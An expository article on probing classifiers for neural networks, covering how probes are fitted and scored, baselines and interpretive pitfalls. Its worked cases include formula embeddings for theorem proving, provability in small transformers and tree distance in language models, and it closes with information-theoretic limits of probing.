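# Probing neural networks for properties they were not trained to encode

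## What a probe is, and what counts as a property the network was not trained on

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a trained neural network to find out whether those numbers contain information about some property of the input. For example, suppose a network is trained to translate English into French without labels marking which sentences are in the past tense. A probe tests whether the tense can still be recovered from the numbers the network computes as it translates.

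The question arises because the people who build neural networks choose the training procedure and leave the rest to optimisation. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". If tense can be read from inside the translation network, the translation may have required it, or the network may only have carried along words that reveal the tense. Telling such cases apart is much of the difficulty of the subject.

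### Representations, layers and frozen weights

A neural network passes its input, converted to numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list of numbers for the next layer. The list produced at one layer for one input is called a representation, and the part of the network that produces it is the encoder. A single vector that stands for a whole sentence or formula is usually called an embedding, and its coordinates are not labelled with meanings. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) studied embeddings with between 100 and 1,000 coordinates, regardless of whether the sentence had five words or seventy.

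Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For the translation network, the loss compares the French words the network produces with those of a reference translation, and it uses no tense labels. A property is untrained if the loss uses no labels for it, though the term covers several different situations.

Before probing a network, researchers freeze it, which means they stop updating its weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once, and insists that the measurement must never influence the model. If the probe's errors were also used to update the network, training the probe would train the property into the network's representation, and a high score would show only that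 the network can learn the property.

### Fitting a probe

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, ran ten probing tests on a range of sentence encoders. Their test for tense goes like this:

1. Choose a property and define it. Here it is the tense of the verb in the main clause, present or past.
2. Label a set of inputs. An automatic parser labelled sentences from a corpus of books, 100,000 for fitting and 10,000 each for tuning and testing, with both tenses equally common.
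3. Run every sentence through the frozen encoder and store the representation.
4. Fit the probe to the stored vectors and their labels. The probe never receives the sentence itself.
5. Score the probe on sentences it was not fitted to. Conneau and colleagues also kept the target verb forms of the two sets apart, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising that a particular form is past.

How step 1 defines the property can change a probe's result. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a network trained on move sequences from Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, without ever being given a picture of the board. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes that classified the same discs as the player's or the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth layer. Lee and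 colleagues conclude that a claim about what a network linearly represents is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

The stage of training also belongs on that list. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fitted to a base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as reinforcement learning on a coding reward changed the model. With a new probe fitted at each stage, the score fell only to 0.792, so part of the apparent loss came from using the original probe on a changed model.

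Following *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), we write $f$ for the network, $f_l(x)$ for its representation of input $x$ at layer $l$, and $g$ for the probe, which maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted property. The $i$-th input $x_i$ has representation $h_i = f_l(x_i)$ and label $y_i$. A linear probe computes $w^\top h_i + b$, that is, it multiplies each coordinate of $h_i$ by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant.

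When the property is a quantity, such as the number of quantifiers in a formula, the usual probe is linear regression. It picks the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is the squared error. The last term, the ridge penalty, penalizes large weights, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary least squares, according to the documentation for scikit-learn's *Ridge*, a standard Python implementation. The penalty is useful when representations have many coordinates and labelled examples are few, because a regression without it can then fit the training labels perfectly but fail to predict the labels of new examples.

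For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a formula contains an implication, a common choice is the linear support vector machine. Code "yes" as $y_i = +1$ and "no" as $y_i = -1$. The probe answers with the sign of $w^\top h + b$, and fitting it means minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i\,(w^\top h_i + b)\right).$$

If an input labelled $+1$ has a $w^\top h + b$ value of 2.3, its loss is 0. At 0.4 it is on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it, so the loss is 0.6. At $-1$ it is on the wrong side, and the loss is 2. Small weights correspond to a wide margin between the classes, and $C$ controls how much margin the probe gives up to avoid errors. In scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, $C$ is the inverse of a penalty like $\alpha$. With more than two classes, one can fit a linear function for each class and predict the class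 with the highest value.

Restricting a probe to a weighted sum tests whether a property is available in a form that a very simple model can use. Alain and Bengio start from the information-theoretic fact that processing cannot add information about the input, so a deep layer never holds more of it than the raw input did. Yet in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, because the layers change the form of the information. A more flexible probe may compute part of the property itself, which is why some studies also run control tasks with randomly assigned labels.

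### Scoring it

Accuracy is the share of held-out inputs that the probe labels correctly. It means little by itself, because a probe that ignores the representation can still score well when one answer is common. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer. Adi and colleagues sorted sentences into eight bins by length. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, but the bins were uneven, so always naming the largest gave 20.1%. Their probes reached 82–87% on embeddings from a recurrent network with enough dimensions, far above that baseline.

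For quantities the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the true values. The documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score* works through a tiny case with true values 1, 2 and 3. Predicting exactly those gives 1. Predicting 2 every time, the mean, gives 0, which makes zero the counterpart of the majority baseline. Predicting 3, 2, 1 gives $-3$: despite the name, the score can be negative, when a probe does worse than the mean.

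A probe's score also needs to be compared with an upper bound. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, probed vectors for single words and pointed out that "put" can be present or past tense depending on its sentence. A probe that sees only the word's vector can't always get the tense right, so Köhn approximated the upper bound by giving each word its most frequent label.

### Where the method came from

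Belinkov names two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, as perhaps the first studies of this kind. Köhn trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense from word vectors in seven languages, including Basque and Swedish. In 2016, Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probes" in work on image networks, but their probes predicted the classes the networks had been trained on. They mentioned only in passing that other labels would work too. The same year, Adi and colleagues used a small neural network to probe sentence vectors for properties outside the loss (length, which words occur, and in what order). In 2018, Conneau and colleagues tested ten properties and compared trained encoders with untrained ones. The procedure applies to any vector representation, including those of logical formulas, for which *A Study of Continuous Vector Representations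 for Theorem Proving* (Purgał, Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2021) develops an encoding.

### Three senses of "not trained on"

A property can be absent from the labels and still be useful for the trained task. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) built a small game to isolate this case. In each round, a network reads four records, each of which places a weight in one of five slots, and predicts the category of the next round's board. The right prediction depends on the total in slot 1 and on what happened in earlier rounds. The labels did not include the total, but a linear probe recovered it in 97–98% of cases, out of 36 possible values. The task requires only knowing whether the total is low, middling or high, so the network held more detail than it needed. The probe's success is not very surprising, though, because the loss rewarded the network for something very close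 to the total.

In other cases, the property merely correlates with something the network was trained on. Conneau and colleagues trained one encoder to write out the grammatical parse of a sentence. The parse tags present and past verbs differently, so tense was untrained only in the narrow sense that it was not itself a label. A probe for tense scored 90.9% on one version of this encoder, above the 85.0% that Conneau and colleagues had estimated as a reasonable upper limit given the parser's mistakes. They call the high score "probably an artifact", because the same parser had supplied both the training targets and the probe's labels, and the encoder had evidently learned the parser's errors.

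Finally, the property may be irrelevant to the task. Adi and colleagues made sentence embeddings by averaging word vectors that had been trained separately on words and their neighbours. Sentence length is no use for that training, and averaging would seem to erase it. Probes still predicted length with 45–65% accuracy. The main reason appears to be that averaging more vectors cancels more of their differences, so the resulting vector tends to be shorter. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly. Irrelevant properties do not always survive, however. In Tsiokos's game, the totals in the four slots irrelevant to the prediction became harder to read, and the probe ended at 5–10%.

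For a large language model, we often have to guess which of these senses a property falls under, because almost any fact about a text might help predict its next word somewhere in the training data. Tsiokos could say which totals mattered only because the rules of the game determined which ones did.

### Four claims a high score may seem to support

Researchers have drawn at least four conclusions from successful probes, and each needs its own evidence. The conclusions cannot be ordered so that each one implies those before it. For example, a network could rely heavily on a word copied from its input without having computed anything.

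A successful probe shows by itself only that the property is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe predicts it on held-out data better than the baseline does. A failed probe does not establish that the property is absent. Adi and colleagues assume that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, but they qualify this with "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". Conneau and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, and used a probe to predict which of 1,000 words the sentence contained. The probe was right 17.5% of the time, against 88.8% for the same architecture with random weights. The autoencoder presumably keeps the words somewhere, since it needs them to reproduce the sentence, and Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stores them in a form their probe could not easily read.

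One probe on one trained network cannot show that training made a property decodable, because that requires a comparison with an untrained network. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of language models on data from industrial machines, includes a probe that detects whether a fault is present from the representations of Qwen3-4B, with an accuracy of 0.83. Simple statistics of the raw signal match that accuracy, and so does a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Training can also make a property harder to decode, as Conneau and colleagues found for sentence length as they trained their translation encoders.

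A stronger claim is that the network computed the property instead of passing it through. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) provides an example of evidence for this. At layer 5 of a model given an addition problem, probes recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, but they could read the first digit of the sum with high accuracy only in deeper layers. If the probe were doing the addition itself, it should have succeeded at layer 5, where both numbers were already available. Such clean cases are uncommon. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* sets three conditions for a test of computed values: the model must produce the value internally, its behaviour must show whether it has the value right, and the value must not appear on the surface of the prompt. Most of the instruments tested in that paper failed to beat the baseline on the model's errors.

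The last claim is that the network uses the property, meaning that its output would change if the information did. A probe's score does not take into account what the network goes on to predict, which Belinkov regards as a main limitation of the method. When asked directly whether a fault was present, the model in *FactoryBench* was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance, although the probe could read the answer from its representations. Probe accuracy can also fail to show which layers matter. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the model Chameleon-7B told tasks apart with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, but the causal effect was localised, with its hub at layer 5.

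## Decoding from a frozen encoder: connectives and quantifier counts in formula embeddings

Logical formulas suit probing well because a program can label their properties, such as whether they contain an implication, without error. The tense probe described above, by contrast, inherited its parser's mistakes. In January 2021, Purgał and colleagues trained networks to turn formulas into vectors, then fitted probes for properties that were not among the training labels. Parsert, Autherith and Kaliszyk had already reported the same probe scores at a conference, in *Property Preserving Encoding of First-order Logic* (2020). This early work used small networks and a very simple probing design, in which a simple model was fitted to the output of a frozen encoder and scored.

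An automated theorem prover searches for a proof by applying rules of inference. Machine learning can guide the search, for example by predicting which known theorems will help to prove a new one, but a neural network needs those theorems as vectors. Purgał and colleagues wanted the vectors to retain more about a formula than the training required, and they used the probes as a "lightweight" test of whether they did.

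### A formula as a string of characters

First-order logic has two kinds of expression, terms and formulas. A term names an object and can be a variable, a constant, or a function applied to other terms. A formula is a claim about objects. The simplest formulas apply a predicate to terms, as in "D and F are disjoint". Connectives build larger formulas out of smaller ones. The five usual connectives are negation ("not"), conjunction ("and"), disjunction ("or"), implication ("if ... then") and equivalence ("exactly when"). Quantifiers form claims about all objects (universal) or at least one (existential).

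The formulas in the study come from TPTP, short for "Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers", a library that writes logic in ordinary keyboard characters. One of them is

`![D]: ![F]: (disjoint(D,F) <=> ~intersect(D,F))`

In words, any D and F are disjoint exactly when they do not intersect. The exclamation mark is the universal quantifier, `<=>` is equivalence and `~` is negation. The correct probe answers for this formula would be "yes" for negation and equivalence, "no" for conjunction, disjunction and implication, and 2 for the number of quantifiers.

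The encoder receives this text as a sequence of up to 256 characters, with no indication of which ones are logical symbols. A learned table turns each character into a vector of 32, 64 or 128 numbers. Purgał and colleagues tried two designs. The convolutional network (CNN) has eight rounds of convolution and pooling. A convolution slides a small set of weights along the text and computes a weighted sum for each short stretch, so it can respond to a pattern anywhere in the text. Pooling merges neighbouring positions by keeping the largest response. The other design, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes the characters one at a time and updates a running state at each one. It has three layers and runs in both directions. Some versions of each design added two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, and some ended in a projection layer that reduced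 the embedding to 32 or 64 numbers.

### The six trained properties

An encoder needs a loss. Here, small classifiers took the embeddings as input and tried to decide six logical properties, and the total loss was the sum of theirs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{p \in P} \mathcal{L}_p .$$

Purgał and colleagues trained the classifiers and the encoder together, and could then discard the classifiers and keep the encoder. For properties that relate two expressions, the encoder processed each expression separately and the classifier received the pair of embeddings.

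The training data came from TPTP's set theory and graph theory problems and the test data from its category theory problems, so the two shared almost no vocabulary. Set theory has predicates such as `member` and `subset`, while category theory has names like `v1_funct_2`. The table gives test accuracies for the encoders with fully connected layers and no projection, as ranges over the three character vector sizes.

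| Trained property | What the classifier decides | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | whether a string obeys the grammar | 76–80% | 51–53% |
| Term versus formula | which of the two an expression is | 97% | 86–97% |
| Subformula | whether one formula is a part of another | 64–67% | 63–64% |
| Modus ponens | whether one formula follows from another in a few simple steps | 92–98% | 47–49% |
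| Alpha-equivalence | whether two expressions differ only in the names of variables | 47–55% | 69–83% |
| Unifiability | whether substituting for variables can make two terms identical | 78–83% | 85–90% |

Modus ponens is the rule that lets us conclude Q from P and "if P then Q". The CNN handled it well, but the LSTM did not handle it at all. On alpha-equivalence, the LSTM did better than the CNN. So even for the properties included in the training loss, an encoder's success depended heavily on its architecture.

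### The probes and their scores

Purgał and colleagues used the CNN with fully connected layers for their main probes. Support vector machines fitted to its embeddings detected connectives with 85% accuracy. A linear regression predicted the number of quantifiers in a formula, and its predictions, rounded to the nearest whole number, were correct for 94% of formulas. With a projection layer added to the encoder, the figures fell to 70% and 84%.

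The 85% probe was presumably linear, but it is described only as a support vector machine with no "kernel modifications". A kernel lets the machine draw curved boundaries. The phrase could mean that no kernel was used, which would make the probe linear, or that the software's default settings were kept. In scikit-learn, the general-purpose support vector classifier uses a kernel that allows curved boundaries by default. The regression for quantifiers doesn't have this ambiguity.

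The drop under projection is perhaps the most informative of these results, because scores on the trained properties fell less. With projection, this CNN still scored about 97% on modus ponens, and its unifiability score rose to 87–90%. Projecting the embedding to 32 numbers lowered well-formedness from 77% to 69% and term versus formula from 97% to 92%, but the probes lost 15 and 10 points. With less space in the embedding, the encoder apparently kept more of the information that helped reduce the training loss than of other information. A simpler explanation is that a probe on a shorter vector has fewer weights, and the study does not distinguish between the two explanations.

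Purgał and colleagues trained most of their encoders with two-layer classifiers, but also tried one-layer classifiers. A one-layer classifier can compute little, so the encoder has to represent the properties in a simple form. The researchers report, without giving figures, that encoders trained this way gave better probe results for simple properties such as the presence of a conjunction. The improvement makes sense because the probe is also a one-layer classifier, the kind these encoders were trained to work with.

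### Why 85% and 94% are hard to interpret

Neither version of the study reports how common each connective was or how the quantifier counts were distributed. These omissions matter a lot. Suppose 90 of 100 test formulas have two quantifiers and the other ten have six. A regression that learned nothing from the embeddings would always predict the mean, 2.4. Its $R^2$ would be 0, but its predictions, rounded to 2, would be right for 90% of the formulas. A score of 94% would improve on this by four formulas.

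Rounding can also make a good probe look bad. If, on the same invented formulas, a regression predicted 2.6 wherever the answer was 2 and 6.6 wherever it was 6, every rounded answer would be wrong, yet $R^2$ would be 0.75. Rounded accuracy counts an error of 0.6 the same as an error of 6. The connective score can be high even when a probe has learned nothing. If each connective occurred in 15% of the formulas, answering "no" every time would score 85%.

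Even if a probe clearly beat such baselines, we would not know where its information came from, and the formula's text is an obvious candidate. According to the list of symbols in TPTP's *Annotated Formulae*, conjunction is the single character `&` and disjunction is `|`. Implication is `=>`, which also occurs inside the symbol for equivalence, and the exclamation mark in `!=` is part of "is not equal to", not a quantifier. A window of three characters is enough to tell these apart, and a convolution computes a weighted sum over such a window. Pooling then keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood, which is close to recording whether the symbol occurred there.

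Libraries already count connectives and quantifiers by ordinary means. The header of a sample TPTP file on docs.rs, a software documentation site, lists 28 connectives by type, including nine negations, ten disjunctions and three conjunctions. The same file shows that "number of quantifiers" needs a definition. One formula contains `? [Y,Z]`, a single existential quantifier symbol that binds two variables, and the header counts the variables. Purgał and colleagues do not specify whether their regression predicted the number of quantifier symbols or the number of variables they bind.

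A text search would find a connective every time, so the ceiling for the first probe is practically 100%. The probe's 85% accuracy means that it got about one answer in seven wrong. The encoder had either lost some of the information about connectives or stored it in a form that the probe could not use.

Another reason for caution is that several of the trained properties reward an encoder for noticing connectives. To make examples of modus ponens, Purgał and colleagues searched TPTP for formulas that contain an implication and used a conjunction to add the implication's "if" part. A typical positive example pairs "(if P then Q) and P", which contains both connectives, with "Q". They also invented examples with random predicate names, in which only the logical symbols are familiar. Telling terms from formulas is even easier, because no term in first-order logic contains a connective or a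 quantifier, so any expression that contains one must be a formula. The connectives were therefore untrained only in the sense that they had no labels of their own, much like the slot total in Tsiokos's game.

Parsert and colleagues also looked up which expressions had the closest embeddings to a given expression, and the results fit this reading. The nearest neighbour of `union(intersection(D,F), intersection(D,I))` was `union(intersection(D,F), difference(D,F))`, which begins with the same 22 characters or so. The nearest neighbours of the variable `D` were `C`, `K` and `L`, which the researchers found unsurprising because the vectors for single letters are nearly all zeros after the first entry. They noted that the encoder kept similar strings close together even when they occurred in different positions. An encoder that mostly preserves its text would behave this way, and a probe could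 also find connectives in its embeddings.

Two simple probes can often use these embeddings to predict the presence of connectives and the number of quantifiers, though the result is modest. The study includes no untrained encoder for comparison, so it is unknown how much training contributed.

### Training on symbols and probing for relations

Purgał and colleagues noted that embeddings trained on hand-picked properties might retain only what helps with those properties. In their 2021 paper, they therefore added an autoencoder, which had to reproduce each formula. Its loss covers the formula's symbols instead of logical relations such as unifiability.

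The reconstruction works down the formula's tree from the root. In the disjointness example, the root is a universal quantifier, the next node is the other quantifier, and the node after that is the equivalence, which has two branches. A single-layer classifier $T$ predicts the root symbol of a tree $t$ from its embedding $\mathrm{enc}(t)$, and a linear map $S_i$ turns $\mathrm{enc}(t)$ into an estimate of the embedding of the $i$-th subtree, $t_i$. Applying $T$ to that estimate predicts the root symbol of $t_i$, and the two steps repeat until they reach the leaves.

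There were two ways of training this. Difference training minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(T(\mathrm{enc}(t)),\, \mathrm{top}(t)\big) + \sum_i \lVert S_i\,\mathrm{enc}(t) - \mathrm{enc}(t_i)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{top}(t)$ is the root symbol and CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the classifier gives the right symbol a high probability. The squared term pulls each estimated subtree towards the embedding that the encoder produces for the subtree on its own. Recursive training drops the squared term. It unfolds the whole tree from the one embedding, classifies the symbol at every node and adds up the cross-entropies, so that an error deep in the tree counts directly.

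The researchers compared four encoders that each produced embeddings of 128 numbers: a CNN, an LSTM, a transformer and WaveNet, a convolutional design that combines increasingly distant positions. The ranges below cover all four. Mizar40 is a set of theorems from a large library of formal mathematics.

| Formulas | Training | Formulas fully decoded | Symbols correctly decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical properties (TPTP) | difference | 42.0–47.4% | 72.9–78.1% |
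| Logical properties (TPTP) | recursive | 86.5–91.6% | 97.9–99.0% |
| Mizar40 | difference | 0.0% | 19.7–29.0% |
| Mizar40 | recursive | 0.5–6.3% | 65.7–73.8% |

On the TPTP formulas, the recursively trained encoders recovered trees up to depth five almost perfectly, while difference training failed on nearly all trees by that depth. The Mizar formulas are longer on average and have a larger vocabulary, and 128 numbers were evidently too few to encode them.

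Purgał and colleagues then froze the encoders and probed for the six logical properties. Each probe had six layers of 128 units with nonlinear functions between layers, making it much larger than a weighted sum. Each cell lists the accuracy after difference training first and the accuracy after recursive training second.

| Property | CNN | WaveNet | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subformula | 0.736 / 0.870 | 0.787 / 0.877 | 0.755 / 0.891 | 0.711 / 0.923 |
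| Modus ponens | 0.920 / 0.893 | 0.903 / 0.866 | 0.941 / 0.916 | 0.498 / 0.946 |
| Term versus formula | 1.000 / 0.979 | 1.000 / 0.990 | 1.000 / 0.995 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Unifiability | 0.988 / 0.975 | 0.991 / 0.991 | 0.990 / 0.990 | 0.989 / 0.990 |
| Well-formedness | 0.969 / 0.988 | 1.000 / 0.992 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 0.996 |
| Alpha-equivalence | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.483 / 1.000 | 0.990 / 1.000 |

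These scores are far higher than those of the encoders trained on the properties themselves, but the tests differ. Here the data was split randomly into training, validation and test sets, so the test formulas share their vocabulary with the training formulas, whereas the earlier encoders were tested on a branch of mathematics absent from their training data.

The encoder's contribution is also less clear. The terms $f(g(x), y)$ and $f(z, h(0))$ are unifiable, because replacing $z$ by $g(x)$ and $y$ by $h(0)$ turns both into $f(g(x), h(0))$. The encoder processes each term separately, so neither embedding can contain the fact that the two unify, and the probe has to compute it from the pair. The same holds for subformulas, modus ponens and alpha-equivalence. For these four relations, the table shows that the embeddings keep the necessary information in a form that a six-layer network can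 use, which is useful to know when building a theorem prover. It does not show that the encoder computed anything about unification.

Difference training often matched recursive training despite decoding only half as many formulas. Purgał and colleagues suggest that the top of the tree is enough to decide some of the properties. Whether an expression is a term or a formula is surely one of them, since the root symbol alone is usually enough to tell. After difference training, the transformer scored at chance on modus ponens and the LSTM scored at chance on alpha-equivalence. Three other encoders trained in the same way scored above 90% on each of these properties, so a probe that failed to train is as plausible a cause as an embedding that lacks the information.

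The practical test was premise selection, in which a probe of the same kind took a theorem and a candidate premise from Mizar40 and predicted whether the premise had been useful in the proof. Half of the candidates had been useful. The probes were right 67–70% of the time, compared with 81% for the best specialised system then available. The recursively trained encoders did slightly better than the others, but even they fully reconstructed at most 6.3% of the Mizar formulas. A vector that has lost much of a theorem's detail may therefore still support a rough judgement about its relevance.

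### Provability inside a small transformer

A connective is visible in the text, but a network has to work out whether a statement follows from others. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) looked for this kind of property in small transformers they trained on puzzles made of facts and rules, where each rule has one to three premises and one conclusion. For example, given the facts A and B and the rules "A and B imply C" and "C implies D", D is provable in two steps. The model has to answer whether D, the query, is provable, and the probe tests whether the provability of C, the intermediate step, can also be decoded from the model's representations.

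Their probe involves no fitting to labels. A transformer's final layer already feeds a set of output weights that score "provable" against "unprovable" for the query. Vompa and Tammet applied those same weights to earlier layers and to every token in the puzzle. Representations drift from layer to layer, so they first had to line them up. If $H^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix of representations at layer $\ell$ and $H^{(\ell^*)}$ the one at the last layer, they looked for the rotation or reflection $R$ that minimises

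$$\lVert H^{(\ell)}R - H^{(\ell^*)} \rVert_F ,$$

the overall distance between the two sets of vectors. This is known as Procrustes alignment. It can turn the whole space but cannot stretch it or combine its coordinates in any nonlinear way, and provability labels play no part in choosing it. So the usual worry that a flexible probe learned the task by itself hardly applies.

They checked the probe's answers against a logic solver and scored them with F1, which combines the share of "provable" answers that were correct with the share of provable statements the probe found. On puzzles that needed up to six steps, F1 rose with the number of layers in the transformer, so the representations in deeper models more clearly separated provable intermediate statements from unprovable ones.

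Vompa and Tammet also tracked the query token through the layers of an eight-layer model. When every rule had one premise, the model reached its answer after roughly $\log_2 \delta$ layers, where $\delta$ is the number of steps required. With three premises per rule, it needed about $\delta$ layers. A six-step puzzle would therefore take about three layers in the first case and six in the second. The first pattern fits merging rules, where "A implies B" and "B implies C" become "A implies C", doubling the reach of a rule at every layer. The second fits forward chaining, where each layer derives the next statement from those already established. Merging rules would skip over B without marking it as provable, so the rising F1 score suggests at least some forward chaining. The researchers treat this as an interpretation and suspect that the model mixes the two strategies.

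"Untrained" also needs a qualification here. The loss contained no label for C at C's position in the puzzle, but in the version that worked best, the model also learned to write out proofs step by step, and a written proof of D includes C. On puzzles of a kind it had not trained on, an eight-layer model's accuracy at answering directly was 85.7% with this extra training and 65.6% without it. The probe's F1 score covers all tokens, including the given facts, which are provable by definition and marked as facts in the input. This makes the score's absolute value hard to interpret, though it would not explain why deeper models score higher.

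Surface features of a puzzle can also correlate with provability. In the original random puzzles, the number of rules whose conclusion is the query had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the query was provable. Vompa and Tammet reduced this to 0.13 by adding pairs of nearly identical puzzles with opposite answers. They concede that a transformer might still find subtler patterns of this kind.

### Tree depth and distance in large language models

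A formula is a tree, and Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested in *H-Probes* whether language models represent the shape of a tree while they navigate one. Each prompt contained a drawing of a binary tree with three or seven nodes, labelled with shuffled numbers. The model had to give the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes continuing to a third. They recorded the model's representation at each node it named in its final answer and reduced it to ten coordinates, which kept about 90% of the variance in most layers.

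They fitted two probes to these vectors. One is a ridge regression for depth, the number of steps from the root. The other is for the distance between nodes, and it looks for a linear map $B$ into at most five dimensions that minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} \big(\lVert Bx_i - Bx_j \rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2 ,$$

where $x_i$ is the representation of the $i$-th node in the answer and $d_{ij}$ the number of steps between nodes $i$ and $j$ in the tree. If it succeeds, ordinary straight-line distance in the small space matches distance along the branches. The table gives the results at the best layer for each model. The R1-distilled models are trained to reason at length before they answer.

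| Model | Correct paths | Distance: mean squared error | Depth: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

Distance became easier to decode as the reasoning models got better at the task, and within each model the probes did better on correct answers than on wrong ones. For depth, the correlation was 0.37, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance and is weak for a property with three possible values. Both probes did better than versions that Dawes and colleagues fitted to shuffled nodes.

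The distance result may have a simpler explanation, though: the representation might only track each node's position in the answer. Suppose the root is 5, its children are 0 and 3, node 6 is below 0, and node 4 is below 3. The shortest path from 6 to 4 is 6, 0, 5, 3, 4. Node 5 is at tree distance two from node 6 and also two places after it in the answer. The two distances match for every pair of nodes on every shortest path, so the distance probe could succeed using position alone. The shuffled baseline can't rule this out, because shuffling the nodes also breaks the link with position. Position tracking would also explain the lower scores on wrong answers, where the path the model writes often isn't the shortest one. Depth runs 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 along the same path, so it is harder to read off from position, and the probes did badly on depth.

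Paths that double back could distinguish between the two explanations, because they return to a node after several steps. Half of the 1,000 prompts had a third node, which made such paths possible, but Dawes and colleagues do not score these paths separately. They plot several, and the plots resemble trees, but they chose most of these examples for their quality.

The study's other tests do not settle this question either. Probes fitted to the small trees still recovered distance well on trees of depth three and four, but the correlation for depth was only 0.2–0.3. In solutions to school mathematics problems, where another language model had labelled the dependencies between steps, the best correlations were 0.26–0.29 for distance and 0.49–0.52 for depth. Later steps tend to lie deeper in such a graph, so position may help the probes here too. On two tasks from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical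 reasoning, the correlation reached 0.91 for depth but only 0.37 for distance, the reverse of the pattern in the small trees.

Dawes and colleagues also removed the directions that the probes had found and reran the models. On mathematics problems that the 14B reasoning model had originally solved, removing the distance directions lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for random directions. For the 14B chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. Something in those directions matters to the answer, but it could be information about the model's position in a chain of steps, since losing that would presumably cause mistakes too.

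## Theory: how much can be read from any sufficiently rich representation

Mathematics partly determines how well a probe should do on a network that learned nothing about the property. A network that never maps two inputs to the same vector preserves every property of its inputs, and with enough coordinates, even random weights can make a property linearly decodable. A linear probe can also fail on a property that the representation fully contains.

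### Encoding adds no information and may lose none

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. If a property $T$ takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, its entropy is $H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$ bits. Whether a formula contains an implication has an entropy of one bit if half of all formulas contain one, and less otherwise. The mutual information between $T$ and a representation $R$,

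$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$.

By the data-processing inequality, no computation on an input $X$ can increase its mutual information with anything else. A frozen encoder $f$ computes its output from the input alone, so $I(T; f(X)) \le I(T;X)$. Now suppose that $f$ is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same vector. Each vector then identifies its input, so an inverse function $f^{-1}$ exists, and applying the inequality to this inverse gives

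$$I(T;X) = I\big(T; f^{-1}(f(X))\big) \le I(T; f(X)) \le I(T;X).$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. An injective encoder therefore keeps all the information about every property of its input, however it was trained.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to BERT, a language model that researchers had often probed for grammar. They assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, reasoning that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Under this assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentences do. They concluded that a perfect probe would teach us about the language but nothing about the representation.

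Their argument also goes against the usual preference for simple probes. A probe's expected log loss cannot be lower than the true $H(T \mid R)$, so an imperfect probe underestimates the mutual information. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

In practice, however, probes are imperfect and evidently do not measure mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of the sentence. BERT's vectors identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's do. Yet in six of eleven languages, the neural-network probes extracted slightly less from BERT, by up to 4.2% of the entropy in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data.

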